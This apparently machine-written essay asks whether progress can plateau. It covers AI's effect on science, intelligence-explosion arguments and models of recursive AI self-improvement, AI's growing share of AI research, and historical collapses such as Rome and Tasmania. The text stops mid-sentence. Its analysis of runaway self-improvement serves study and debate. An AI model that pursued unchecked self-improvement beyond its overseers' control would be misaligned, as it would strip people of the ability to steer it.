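Even with a limit of five papers per author, the public list that STOC posted after the deadline has 1,665 submissions, about twice the usual number. With only one reader per paper, each of the committee's 99 members would have about 17 to read. The count does not show how many of these papers AI wrote or how many are good. But reviewers now have less time per result, and the committee is using that time for work that somebody understands. The other papers are public too, so the rules delay recognition more than discovery.

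### More hypotheses than laboratories can test

Most sciences have no equivalent of Lean. A chemist who wants to know whether a molecule works has to make it and test it.

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science* (2026) and found that nearly half use AI every day. The scientists estimated that it saves them almost seven hours a week on average, and they spend most of that time on more research. But about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. The scientists also said that they spend a lot of time checking AI's output and that they lean towards safer questions. AI helps less with laboratory work, according to the headline of an article by Hall, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

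Suppose a laboratory thinks of ten hypotheses a month and can test ten. If AI doubles the number of ideas but speeds up experiments by only 10%, the laboratory tests eleven a month and adds nine to its backlog. It still makes more progress than before, and the gain is more than 10% if it can now pick the best eleven of the twenty. A growing backlog therefore shows that experiments have become a bottleneck, not that progress has stopped. Faster thinking will help less and less until experiments speed up too.

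Saving seven hours in a 45-hour week leaves time for about 18% more work. By Bloom and colleagues' figures for the whole US economy, that gain would make up for only about three years of the long decline in research productivity. To offset the decline permanently, the gain would have to keep growing, which it may do as the models keep improving.

The estimate could also be wrong because it comes from a survey, and people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. In an experiment METR ran in the first half of 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had slowed them down by 19%. Although the tools are far better now, people may still misjudge how much time they save.

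Records of how scientists use AI also show that its help is uneven. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. The scientists followed up about a third of their requests to have something clarified, checked or revised, and did so more often when the request needed more expertise. According to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), Anthropic's study of about 207,000 research sessions, *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), found that scientists used AI most where it already performs well and not on the problems they find hardest.

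All three studies come at least partly from companies that sell AI. These companies have a reason to find large benefits, so their findings about bottlenecks are more credible because they run against that interest. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Mihai Codreanu of Google says that discovery is still constrained by tasks that AI may not yet be very good at.

Drug approvals and national productivity would be better evidence than surveys, but they respond slowly. A drug that regulators approve in 2026 usually entered human trials years before the current models existed, so approvals can't yet show whether those models find better drugs. AI also can't shorten a trial that must follow patients for five years to see whether they survive, although it might improve the choice of what to test. National productivity covers many industries that barely use AI, and it also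 rises and falls with the business cycle, so a good or bad year would reveal little about AI's effect on research.

### How fast can organisations change?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that how quickly AI has effects will depend more on people and organisations than on AI's abilities. They expect those abilities to keep improving quickly and call AI transformative. But they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks, and they expect that institutions will need reform before they can benefit fully.

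Electric power followed this course, as the economic historian Paul David described in 1990. American factories started buying electric motors in the late 19th century, but many put one large motor where the steam engine had been and kept the old shafts and belts. Although the motors had been good enough for decades, the big gains did not come until the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their factories with a separate motor for each machine.

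If AI follows the same course, the result will be a delay rather than a plateau, because slow organisations can still change and the unused results will remain available. The delay may vary greatly between industries. AI took over most of the coding at Anthropic within a few years. Software companies can try a new method in an afternoon and undo it if it fails, whereas a hospital or an aircraft maker needs approval first, often for good reasons.

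Kapoor and colleagues' argument is weakest where AI can do the adapting itself, for example by rewriting the old software that keeps a company from changing its methods. It is strongest where the obstacle is a law, a shortage of equipment or a disagreement about what people want, none of which is a limit on how much complexity people can manage.

### Using what nobody understands

The complexity argument assumes that people have to manage a technology to improve it. But people have often used technologies they did not fully understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works. AI has made such cases more common. The AI system AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins from their amino acid sequences, and biologists have used its predictions widely, although it did not give them a theory of how proteins fold.

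In both cases, people could check the result without understanding it. Doctors could see whether a patient's fever went down, and biologists can compare a predicted shape with one measured in the laboratory. Lean similarly lets people check a proof they don't understand. A limit on human understanding no longer has to stop progress when results can be checked quickly and reliably. But someone who understands the work still has to judge it when checks are slow or missing, as with a new research direction.

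Understanding also helps people improve what they have. Once chemists knew that aspirin blocks certain enzymes, they could look for drugs that are easier on the stomach and block only the enzyme most involved in pain and inflammation. If AI systems also make the improvements, progress may continue without people having this knowledge. But they would then depend on those systems for upkeep too, and if the systems failed, people would be left with technology they could use but not repair.

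## Would a superhuman intelligence escape the limit or meet one of its own?

A machine that can do research escapes some of the limits on people, because it doesn't grow old and its developers can copy everything it has learned. But it would still have to find improvements, and these may get harder to find no matter how intelligent it is. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on how fast they get harder to find. For progress to plateau, there would have to be some other obstacle, such as a part of the work that no machine can ever take over.

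### A researcher that developers can copy

If a subject takes ten years to learn, a thousand human experts spend a total of ten thousand years learning it. An AI system has to learn it only once, and its developers can then run a thousand copies. In the illustration with a fifty-year working life, progress stopped when learning took up everybody's time. Copies that start with the knowledge don't have this problem. They can also share upkeep, so the number of systems they can maintain rises in proportion to the number of copies.

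Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that if AI matched expert AI researchers and cost about as much to run as today's systems, one leading developer's computers could do the work of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. Sandberg (2010) surveys growth models in *An overview of models of technological singularity* and finds that minds that people can copy would make extremely rapid growth likely.

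Copies of a trained AI model don't have to learn again, but each new generation must still be trained, which can take three months or more. A larger workforce also spends a larger share of its effort on catching up. In the model by Nunn and colleagues in which everyone knows who is ahead, a thousand times as many researchers advance only about 32 times as fast.

### Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion

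The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's idea of an intelligence explosion into an argument with three premises:

1. People will build AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. Soon afterwards, there will be AI more intelligent than any person.
3. Soon after that, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

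Each premise allows for what Chalmers calls defeaters, such as a disaster or a decision to stop. By "soon" he means within decades.

He supports the second premise by pointing out that people can usually extend the methods they use to build software. Copying a human brain would be an exception, since a more exact copy would not be more intelligent. Neural network training can be extended, and developers have kept getting more capable systems by training them better and on a larger scale.

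The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which is that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each system can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, 49 generations multiply intelligence by more than a hundred. The thesis only has to hold for enough generations to reach that level.

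Speed could add to the effect. In an example that Chalmers takes from earlier writers, designers who run on computers need two years of thinking to double the computers' speed. The doublings then take two years, one year, six months and so on, so infinitely many fit into four years. Chalmers accepts that physical limits would stop the process before then. The acceleration would end even sooner if every new system took three months to train, because the generations would stop getting shorter after the fourth. If each generation were 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence would then grow at a fast but steady 46% a year.

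Chalmers's argument works for any ability that helps to create systems with more of the same ability, so it doesn't need intelligence to be a single quantity. He suggests programming as one such ability. Other abilities then improve only if they are correlated with it. Whether they are is uncertain for current AI, which METR found to be much better at tasks with checkable answers than at tasks that call for judgement.

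### When each improvement makes the next one harder

In his 1998 reply to Vinge, Robin Hanson pointed out that the intelligence explosion assumes each improvement is no harder than the last. Under that assumption, an engineer who repeatedly makes herself 1% smarter would finish each improvement faster and become infinitely intelligent within a finite time. But she would probably start with the easiest improvements, and the later ones would take more work.

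Hanson gave several examples. Schools teach the most valuable ideas first, so extra years eventually add less. Average IQ scores rose during the 20th century but did not accelerate. Computers made engineers far more capable without speeding up Moore's law, because chips became harder to design at the same time. The IQ example is the weakest, because most people with higher scores were not working on ways to raise IQ, whereas the chip engineers were at least partly working on their own tools.

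Chalmers considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle within AI itself, though he thought it more likely that people or machines would choose not to continue. In his example, a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on, so the total gain stays below about 21% however many generations follow. In a similar example from Walsh's *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), a system can improve itself infinitely many times without exceeding twice its original intelligence.

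These are true plateaus, but they depend on the gains halving at each step. If the gains were 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on (10% divided by the step number), there would be no ceiling, although the first doubling would take about 600 steps.

Walsh also distinguishes being good at a task from being good at getting better. A system may solve hard problems without being able to design a better problem solver. In his example, neural networks in 2016 had learned to recognise speech, but people still had to think of every improvement to the networks. AI now does part of that research, so the example is out of date, but the distinction still matters.

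In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond. The first fish are easy to catch, and the rest are deeper and warier. A better angler catches more, but the pond still empties. Thorstad grants that AI would handle large amounts of knowledge better than people do. AI could therefore lift the burden of knowledge that Benjamin Jones measured, but it would still run out of easy discoveries.

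Thorstad also criticizes the evidence for proportionality. Chalmers mentions Alan Turing, whose advantage in design ability over an average person led to the computer. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He adds that many people may have been more intelligent than Turing but worse at designing machines. Both replies are fair and leave the thesis with little direct support. But Thorstad argues only against a long period of acceleration and doesn't predict that improvement will stop.

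### Naam's calculation

Ramez Naam tried to show how quickly self-improvement would slow down. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, he assumes that the work of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. If a human team has built an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team, that AI can design a successor 40% more intelligent than itself. The successor can then design an AI 19% more intelligent than itself, and the gains keep shrinking, so in total they only double the first AI's intelligence.

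The arithmetic is right. If the team's intelligence is 1 and the AI's is 2, designing the AI takes 2² = 4 units of work, which is what the team can do per round. The AI can do twice as much, 8 units, which is enough to design a mind of intelligence √8, or 2.83. That mind can do 11.3 units, enough for 3.36. The series approaches 4, because a mind of intelligence 4 does 16 units of work per round, the amount needed to design another mind of intelligence 4.

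This shows where the ceiling comes from. Naam's designers start from nothing in every round, so the last one spends all its effort designing its own equal. Real engineers keep the previous design and pay only for the improvement. Naam also gives every round the same amount of computing power. The table shows what happens to intelligence when one of these assumptions changes:

| Round | Naam's assumptions | Each designer builds on the last design | Computing power doubles every round |
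|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 8 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 6.8 | 16 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 8.6 | 32 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 17.8 | 1,024 |

When designers build on earlier work, intelligence keeps rising without limit, by nearly two units a round, although the percentage gains shrink. The plateau therefore occurs because designers start over each round, not because of the square.

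The writer Gwern criticises Naam in *Complexity no Bar to AI* for assuming fixed resources, since an intelligent machine could obtain more computers. The last column supports this, but by the tenth round the machine needs 512 times its initial computing power, and somebody would have to build the chip factories and power stations to provide it.

Gwern also objects that a rule such as the square describes only how fast difficulty grows, not how hard the problem is to begin with. Better code or specialised chips can make the same calculation many times faster. A hundredfold speed-up would raise Naam's ceiling from 4 to 400, even if his other assumptions held.

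Computers may be able to find a nearly perfect answer to a problem even when finding the perfect one is hopeless. Naam's examples of hard problems include protein folding, where computers can solve the exact equations only for tiny systems, but AlphaFold 2 predicts protein shapes without solving those equations. Gwern mentions a similar case from route planning, where a computer found a tour of 1.9 million cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible length.

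Naam also argues that companies are already superhuman intelligences. Intel combines tens of thousands of people with huge numbers of computers, and uses its chips to design better chips. The result was Moore's law, whose doubling time stayed roughly constant instead of shrinking, so a feedback loop doesn't have to lead to an explosion. But people still did much of Intel's design work, and better chips did not make them think any faster. If AI did their work too, better software would speed up all of the design work.

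### How much a small advantage is worth

Even a machine that stopped improving at Naam's ceiling would be four times as intelligent as the entire team that built it. Gwern points out that an intelligence explosion doesn't have to go on forever to matter, as long as it ends well above the human level. Such a machine could probably improve technologies that had become too complex for people.

Small advantages can also add up. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen's highest chess rating, 2882, with the 3358 of Komodo, a leading chess program in 2016. If one player's rating is *d* points higher, that player's expected share of the points is

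1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

With a 476-point rating advantage, Komodo should take about 94% of the points. If that is also its chance of winning each game, it would win a five-game match 99.8% of the time. To do this, the program needs to be only slightly better at each move.

In another argument, Thorstad cites research by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather forecasts and other results. However, every 400 points in a chess rating multiply a player's odds by ten, so the odds grow exponentially when the rating rises linearly. Thorstad challenged his opponents to name a plausible measure that grows exponentially. METR's time horizons are now one candidate, although task length is not the same as intelligence.

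### The returns parameter

Economists can avoid the problem of measuring intelligence by asking only how much research AI can do. Let *A* be the research that AI does per year on a fixed set of computers, and *C* the total research effort that has gone into improving it. In the simplest model,

*A* = *C*^*r*

The returns parameter *r* is the number of times performance doubles for each doubling of total effort. If AI does all the research itself, then also

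d*C*/d*t* = *A*

To double *A*, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). But AI now works twice as fast as it did during the previous doubling. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the results are:

| *r* | Each doubling takes, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
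| 1.9 | 0.72 times as long | 3.4 years | infinite after 3.6 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 6.3 years | infinite after 9.2 years |
| 1 | equally long | 10 years | steady exponential growth |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 54 years | slows forever, no limit |
| 0.5 | twice as long | 1,023 years | slows forever, no limit |

An *r* of 0.5 corresponds to Naam's square rule without the starting over. When *r* is below 1, *A* eventually grows in proportion to *t*^(*r*/(1−*r*)), so this is again a slowdown rather than a plateau.

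The model also shows why falling research productivity does not rule out an explosion. In terms of the economists' growth equation, *r* is 1/(1 − *φ*) if researchers never duplicate each other's work. Jones's figures imply an *r* of about 5 for chip density and about a third for the whole US economy. Thorstad uses chips as a prime example of ideas getting harder to find, but if each doubling of chip density had also doubled the number of researchers, progress would have accelerated sharply. In the economy as a whole, doubling the number of researchers each time productivity doubled would not be nearly enough.

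### What is *r* for AI?

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate that once AI could take over AI research completely, software would improve between 2 and 32 times as fast as it did from 2020 to 2024, with a middle estimate of 8. They estimate about a 60% chance that progress would then keep accelerating, at least at first.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used historical data from three branches of AI research and got central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9, according to Chan and colleagues. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. A year's progress at the present pace would then take five weeks. (Several of these authors work at OpenAI or Anthropic, though others are academics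 with no such job.)

Tadepalli (2026) explains in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that a single number may leave out something important. The simple model lets quantity replace quality, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from *efficiency*, the amount of work it does per unit of computing power on those tasks.

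Capability and efficiency each have their own returns, and an explosion requires both to be above 1. If only efficiency improves, progress is held up by the tasks that people still have to do. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more and more tasks. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. The efficiency estimate is barely above 1, and its 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurred in 49% of his simulations.

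The data are too poor to show whether the true value of *r* is above or below 1. To estimate *r*, researchers divide the growth rate of performance by the growth rate of effort. If effort doubles every year and efficiency triples, *r* is about 1.6. If efficiency grows by only 50%, *r* is about 0.6. Tadepalli notes that published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes the disagreement among experts to flawed data and models, and calls for experiments to replace them.

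Past progress also came while companies were buying far more computing power. If the extra computers produced some of the gains, estimates of *r* will be too high for a future in which only the number of AI researchers grows. The value of *r* may also change. If it starts at 1.2 and falls by 0.05 with every doubling, progress speeds up for four doublings and then begins to slow.

### The work that stays slow

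Brooks's calculation for programming tools applies to any kind of work. If a share *s* of the work takes no time and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job goes 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. If AI does 80% of a project in no time, the project goes only five times as fast. Thorstad uses a similar example to argue that a single bottleneck could hold up self-improvement.

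A bottleneck sets a permanent ceiling only if its share of the work stays fixed. If AI takes over half of the remaining human work every year, the maximum speed doubles every year. Tadepalli's condition for capability therefore concerns how fast the human share shrinks, and it allows an explosion even though people always keep some of the tasks.

The law also assumes that extra work on one task can never make up for too little work on another. Often it can, at least partly. A researcher who has few chances to run experiments, for example, can plan each one more carefully. Tadepalli measures this with an elasticity *σ*, which is 0 when tasks cannot replace each other at all. With unlimited computing power, the maximum speed-up is then

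(1/(1 − *s*))^(1/(1−*σ*))

If AI can do 80% of the tasks and *σ* is 0, this gives the same factor of five. If *σ* is 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, the maximum is about 62. The strength of a bottleneck therefore depends on a quantity that economists can only estimate roughly.

Besides ideas, AI researchers need computers to run experiments. In the main analysis of *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu found that more thinking can replace computing power. But by Chan and colleagues' account of the evidence, a software-driven explosion looks impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models. Nobody outside the companies knows whether they have to. Small experiments can mislead researchers about large models, but better methods of extrapolation might make them more useful.

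Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace. Models can make up for this by learning from their own attempts at problems whose answers are easy to check, which include some problems in AI research.

The economy contains many more slow tasks than AI research does. Charles Jones calls these tasks weak links because they limit total output. In a 2026 paper, he and Christopher Tonetti expect automation to speed up economic growth, but only gradually, since output still depends on the tasks that people do. If tasks that take up 5% of all work became free, the economy would grow by about 5% once, and further improvement in those tasks would add nothing.

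Davidson and colleagues reply with a model that covers research on hardware as well as software, in which an explosion is possible despite such bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough in both. Chan and colleagues, who cite this result, admit that there are no data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much those tasks will slow the rest. Jones has the better evidence about the past, when new machines took decades to spread through the economy, but the past may not be a good guide to machines that can also design and install their own replacements.

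### How much AI research does AI do?

Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. Chan and colleagues describe this as work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision, and put the share in March at 1%. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models, so its accuracy depends on how well those models can judge who led a piece of work. If the models make the same mistakes every month, the estimated increase is more reliable than the estimated share for any one month.

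By Amdahl's law, research would go 1.35 times as fast if that 26% took no time at all. This fits Anthropic's risk report of the same month, which, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), described the company's research as significantly faster because of AI but not yet twice as fast. The true speedup could be higher, because Claude also helps with the work people lead, or lower, if people give Claude jobs they would otherwise have left undone.

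The feedback loop therefore exists, but people still control its speed. Human code review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Choosing what to try next might also have remained a human task. Anthropic tested Claude on difficult decisions from real research sessions, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that it matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This is rapid improvement on the kind of open-ended task where AI has been weakest, but the test covered only single steps, not the choice of a whole research programme.

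The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers the trend unlikely to stall because it has shown no sign of flattening so far. This is weak evidence, since a curve that will flatten looks exponential at first. This one must flatten, because the share of research that AI leads cannot exceed 100%, and the level at which it flattens determines how much research can speed up. Under Amdahl's law, the maximum speed-up is 2.5 times if AI ends up with 60% of the work and a thousand times if it ends up with 99.9%. The rise from 1% to 26% is consistent with either outcome.

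Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring it requires evidence from inside the companies. Chan and colleagues want governments to require companies to report such evidence, including how they divide their spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Those figures would also allow much better estimates of *r*.

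### Where self-improvement might end

Software on a fixed set of computers cannot improve forever, because every task requires some minimum number of steps. OpenAI proved such a lower limit for matrix multiplication. Davidson and Houlden include these limits in their model, so progress slows as software approaches them. If the best possible software were a thousand times as efficient as today's, efficiency could double only ten times, whatever the value of *r*. After that, AI could do more research only as fast as factories could supply more computers.

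Hardware has limits too. Thorstad notes that the transistors on the best chips are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom. Walsh suggests that intelligence itself may have limits, and sees little reason to assume they lie far above the human level. Chalmers argues that it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to stop near the maximum. Chalmers has the stronger case, because the brain had to fit into a skull and run on about 20 watts, constraints that don't apply to the machines engineers build.

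A superhuman mind could also meet a complexity limit in the strict sense, if its own design became too complex for it to improve. In McNerney and colleagues' model, connections between parts would slow its improvement but never stop it, and the mind could use its extra ability to divide its design into modules.

Sandberg describes a more final limit. If the universe contains only a finite number of useful facts, knowledge might follow a logistic curve and level off when few are left to find. A machine that reached this plateau would have nothing important left to discover. Vinge's programmers stop much earlier, when plenty could still be improved but they have no way to do it.

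## Could a civilisation stay at a plateau?

A plateau lasts only if people can return to it after a war, an epidemic or a long drought. It becomes a decline if they permanently lose some technology in each disaster, and it turns out to be only a pause if something restarts progress. In the equations for learning and upkeep, technology returns to its old ceiling once the population recovers. Real societies may be less stable, because their technology also helps keep people alive.

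### After a shock

If a disaster halves the average skill in Mesoudi's simpler model but kills nobody, skill is back at about 95% of its old level after ten generations. Losses in that model shrink along with skill, so with his values a fifth of the remaining gap closes each generation. A deadly disaster also lowers the ceiling on skill. If the population falls from 100 to 10, the ceiling drops by 44% and stays there until the population grows again.

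The more of its engineers a society needs for upkeep, the less able it is to withstand losing some of them. In the example with a million engineers, each system needs twenty engineers to maintain it. A society with 40,000 systems has 200,000 engineers to spare, so it could lose a fifth of its engineers and still keep everything running. At the ceiling of 50,000 systems, it has none to spare. If an epidemic then kills a tenth of the engineers, 5,000 systems go without maintenance.

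Losses can also cause further losses. abramdemski (2021), in *Progress, Stagnation, & Collapse*, suggests that technology needs a certain number of people to support it. If the population falls below that number, people lose the technology, and if it helped to feed them, the population falls again. Suppose a 10% fall in population costs a society 5% of its technology, which lowers the population by another 2.5%, and so on. The population ends up about 13% smaller. But if each fall in population were as large as the one before, the decline would continue until something broke the link between population and technology.

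The post's example is the collapse of several Mediterranean civilisations around 1200 BC. According to one theory, costly infrastructure and dependence on trade caused the collapse. A reader preferred the historian Robert Drews's explanation, that infantry with javelins had learned to defeat the chariots that protected the rulers.

### Vinge's three long-term futures

In his 2007 talk, Vinge called the first decades after a failed Singularity the "Age of Failed Dreams". He then sketched three ways in which the following millennia could go:

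- In "A Return to MADness", environmental stress drives countries back to the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War. (MAD stands for mutually assured destruction.) One "bad afternoon" they fight the war, and the survivors gradually die out.
- In "The Golden Age", the population settles peacefully at around 3 billion, education spreads and everybody has a high standard of living. Much later, both population and technological power increase somewhat.
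- In "The Wheel of Time", disasters and recoveries follow one another. Archaeologists and "software dumpster divers", who recover lost tools from old programs, become the most important people.

Vinge found the Wheel of Time much more plausible than the Golden Age, and according to his host's summary of the talk, he thought it the most probable of the three scenarios. He argued that because nature keeps changing and people's own technology can do terrible damage, a huge disaster will happen sooner or later, however well they plan. He admitted that we know almost nothing about how far civilisation would fall each time or how long it would take to recover, except that the worst disaster could kill everyone.

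Only the Golden Age resembles a plateau, and even there Vinge expected people to eventually become something greater. He also thought a long calm period would let people run gentle experiments, such as living much longer. People who expected to be alive in 500 years would have a personal reason to plan that far ahead.

His main proposal was to found settlements in space that could survive without help from Earth. If ten settlements each had a 10% chance of collapsing in a given century, independently of one another, the chance that all ten would collapse in that century would be one in ten billion. The surviving settlements could then help any that had collapsed. The risks would have to be independent, though, since a war or a shared software fault could hit all the settlements at once.

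### Why Tainter expects collapse

Tainter's theory gives a general reason for the falls in Vinge's wheel. In *Social complexity and sustainability* (Tainter, 2006), complexity means the specialists, offices and rules of a whole society as well as its technology, and collapse means a rapid loss of that complexity. His argument has five steps:

1. New problems keep arising, and societies usually solve them by adding complexity.
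2. Every addition costs labour, energy, money or time, both to create and to maintain.
3. People choose the cheapest solutions first, so later ones bring less benefit for the same cost.
4. The total cost uses up more and more of what a society could have saved for emergencies.
5. Eventually a shock that the society could once have absorbed brings it down.

Tainter supports the third step with examples from farming and education. Between 1850 and 1910, American dairy farmers got 50% more milk from each cow, but 17.5% less for the same labour. In the Soviet Union in 1924, each of the first two years of schooling raised a worker's skill by 14.5%, the third by 8%, and each of the next three by 4% to 5%. The falling number of patents per inventor, which he later measured with two colleagues, would be another example.

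His figures for American health care are less convincing. He divides life expectancy by the share of national income spent on health, and finds that the result fell by nearly 60% between 1930 and 1982. But if spending tripled as a share of income, life expectancy would have to triple to keep the ratio steady, which no health system could achieve.

An invented example shows how the reserve disappears. Suppose the benefit of complexity is 20 times the square root of what a society spends on it:

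| Spending on complexity | Benefit | Left over |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 | 75 |
| 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 225 | 300 | 75 |
| 400 | 400 | 0 |

A society that spends 100 can survive a disaster that costs 90, but one that spends 225 could not, even though it solves more of its problems.

The society would be safest if it stopped at 100, and it might stay there indefinitely, as Vinge's programmers do. Tainter doubts that it can stop, because problems continue to arrive and each one seems worth solving at the time. He also argued in 1988, as Butterick recounts in *The collapse of complex societies*, that a country that chose to slow down would be at the mercy of rivals that did not. He concluded that the next collapse would be global, because countries now compete with and depend on one another too closely to collapse separately.

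Vinge's plateau requires the cost of keeping things as they are to stay level once progress stops, but in Tainter's theory that cost keeps rising. Plant breeders already face a mild version of this problem, since they have to replace crop varieties as pests adapt.

### The case of Rome

Tainter's main example is the Roman Empire. *Resource Transitions and Energy Gain* (Tainter, Allen and colleagues, 2003) explains that conquest at first paid for itself, because the Romans seized wealth that other peoples had saved over generations. By 167 BC they could stop taxing themselves at home. But they could seize each treasure only once, and then had to govern and defend each conquered province for centuries from its yearly harvests.

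Taxes barely covered normal costs, so emperors paid for emergencies by putting less silver in the coins. Nero cut the silver in the main coin from 98% to 93% in AD 64, and two centuries later it was down to 1.9%. Between 235 and 284, the empire had 26 legitimate emperors, perhaps 50 usurpers and almost constant war.

Diocletian and Constantine then doubled the army and built a much larger administration, which taxed people according to a list of households and fields. Taxes apparently doubled between 324 and 364. In some provinces, farmers abandoned up to a third or a half of the arable land. In 476, soldiers whom the government could no longer pay overthrew the last emperor in Italy. The added complexity had helped the empire last longer but had not made it richer.

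Archaeology has undermined part of this account. According to History News Network's *Why Did Rome Fall?*, archaeologists since the 1970s have counted ancient farms by dating the pottery that modern ploughs bring to the surface. They found that farming in most of the empire peaked in the fourth century, when heavy taxes were supposedly ruining it. The article attributes Rome's fall mainly to outsiders. Persia became a rival superpower in the third century, and the Huns later set off two waves of migration into the empire, in 376–380 and 405–408. The migrants destroyed Roman armies and occupied land whose taxes would have paid for new ones.

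Tainter's theory is compatible with a farming boom, because it concerns what a state has left after its expenses. An empire with record harvests may still have nothing to spare if its army has doubled. According to the article itself, the state could not raise farm output any further when the crisis came. The eastern half of the empire is harder for Tainter to explain. It had the same institutions and lasted centuries longer, so complexity alone can't have destroyed the west.

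Historians disagree even about whether Rome fell. ACOUP's *Rome* (2022) describes how many came to stress continuity between the empire and the Middle Ages, and how others have since argued that Rome did fall and that the fall was a disaster.

Collapse is only one of three outcomes Tainter describes. After plague and invasion, the eastern Roman empire halved its soldiers' pay in 616 and again around 659, then gave them land to support themselves instead. It simplified its government, and education shrank to little more than reading and arithmetic. The empire recovered, and after 840 it nearly doubled in size. Western Europe followed a third course. Its states kept adding complexity, with some armies growing tenfold between 1500 and 1700, and supported it with resources from overseas and later with fossil fuels. Tainter attributes this partly to luck, because there happened to be new resources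 to find.

None of these societies stayed at a plateau, but they were all large states with powerful enemies. Tainter and colleagues point out that subsistence farmers, who live on each year's sunlight, have lasted for 12,000 years. A society may therefore find it easier to stay at a plateau with a low level of technology than with a high level that requires using up its fuel.

### Did Tasmania lose technology because it had too few people?

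Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia around 12,000 years ago, as Mesoudi explains in *Model 9*, an online tutorial. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Henrich (2004) argued that its people then lost valuable skills over roughly 8,000 years, including how to make bone tools, warm clothing, fishing spears and boomerangs. He attributed this to the small number of people who could still learn from one another.

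In Henrich's model, which Mesoudi later extended, a larger population can make up for greater losses in copying. Skill rises if the population is larger than

*N* = e^(*α*/*β* − *ε*)

where *α* is the typical loss in copying, *β* the spread of results and *ε* about 0.577. If *α*/*β* is 4, as in Mesoudi's example, 31 people are enough. If a harder skill raises the ratio to 9, it takes about 4,550 people, close to common estimates of Tasmania's population when Europeans arrived. At 12 it takes about 91,000. A group that becomes isolated could therefore lose its most difficult skills while its simple ones continue to improve.

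Krist Vaesen and three colleagues disputed this in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). Archaeologists have direct evidence for only some of the losses, mainly those of bone tools and fishing. Tasmanians may never have had some of the other items on the list, and they may have needed less sewn clothing as the climate warmed after the ice age. Vaesen and colleagues also questioned the assumption that everyone copies the best person. If children mostly learn from their parents, population size matters much less.

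Statistical comparisons of other societies disagree about whether population size affects toolmaking. Mark Collard and colleagues found in 2005 that the tools of 20 hunter-gatherer groups depended on how risky their environment was, not on population size. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd found in 2010 that, across ten Pacific islands, larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools, and more complex ones. Both samples are small, and contact between groups makes it hard to say how large any one population was.

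The evidence from Tasmania is therefore too weak to show how much technology a given number of people can support. It is also a poor guide to a society with writing, where a skill can survive in books or recordings after its last expert has died. Industrial technology still needs large numbers of people, because somebody has to do each specialised job. A thousand survivors could not staff a chip factory and all its suppliers, even with perfect instructions.

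### A standstill because there are fewer people

Progress could also stop just because people have fewer children, without a disaster or a complexity limit. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Charles Jones notes that women in high-income countries were having about 1.7 children on average, when slightly more than two are needed to keep a population steady. He asks what happens to economic growth if the number of people who might have ideas shrinks by a fixed percentage every year.

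Write *g* for the current growth rate of technology, *η* for the yearly decline in population and *φ*, as before, for the effect of past discoveries on new ones. If people never duplicate each other's work, technology and living standards eventually rise by a factor of

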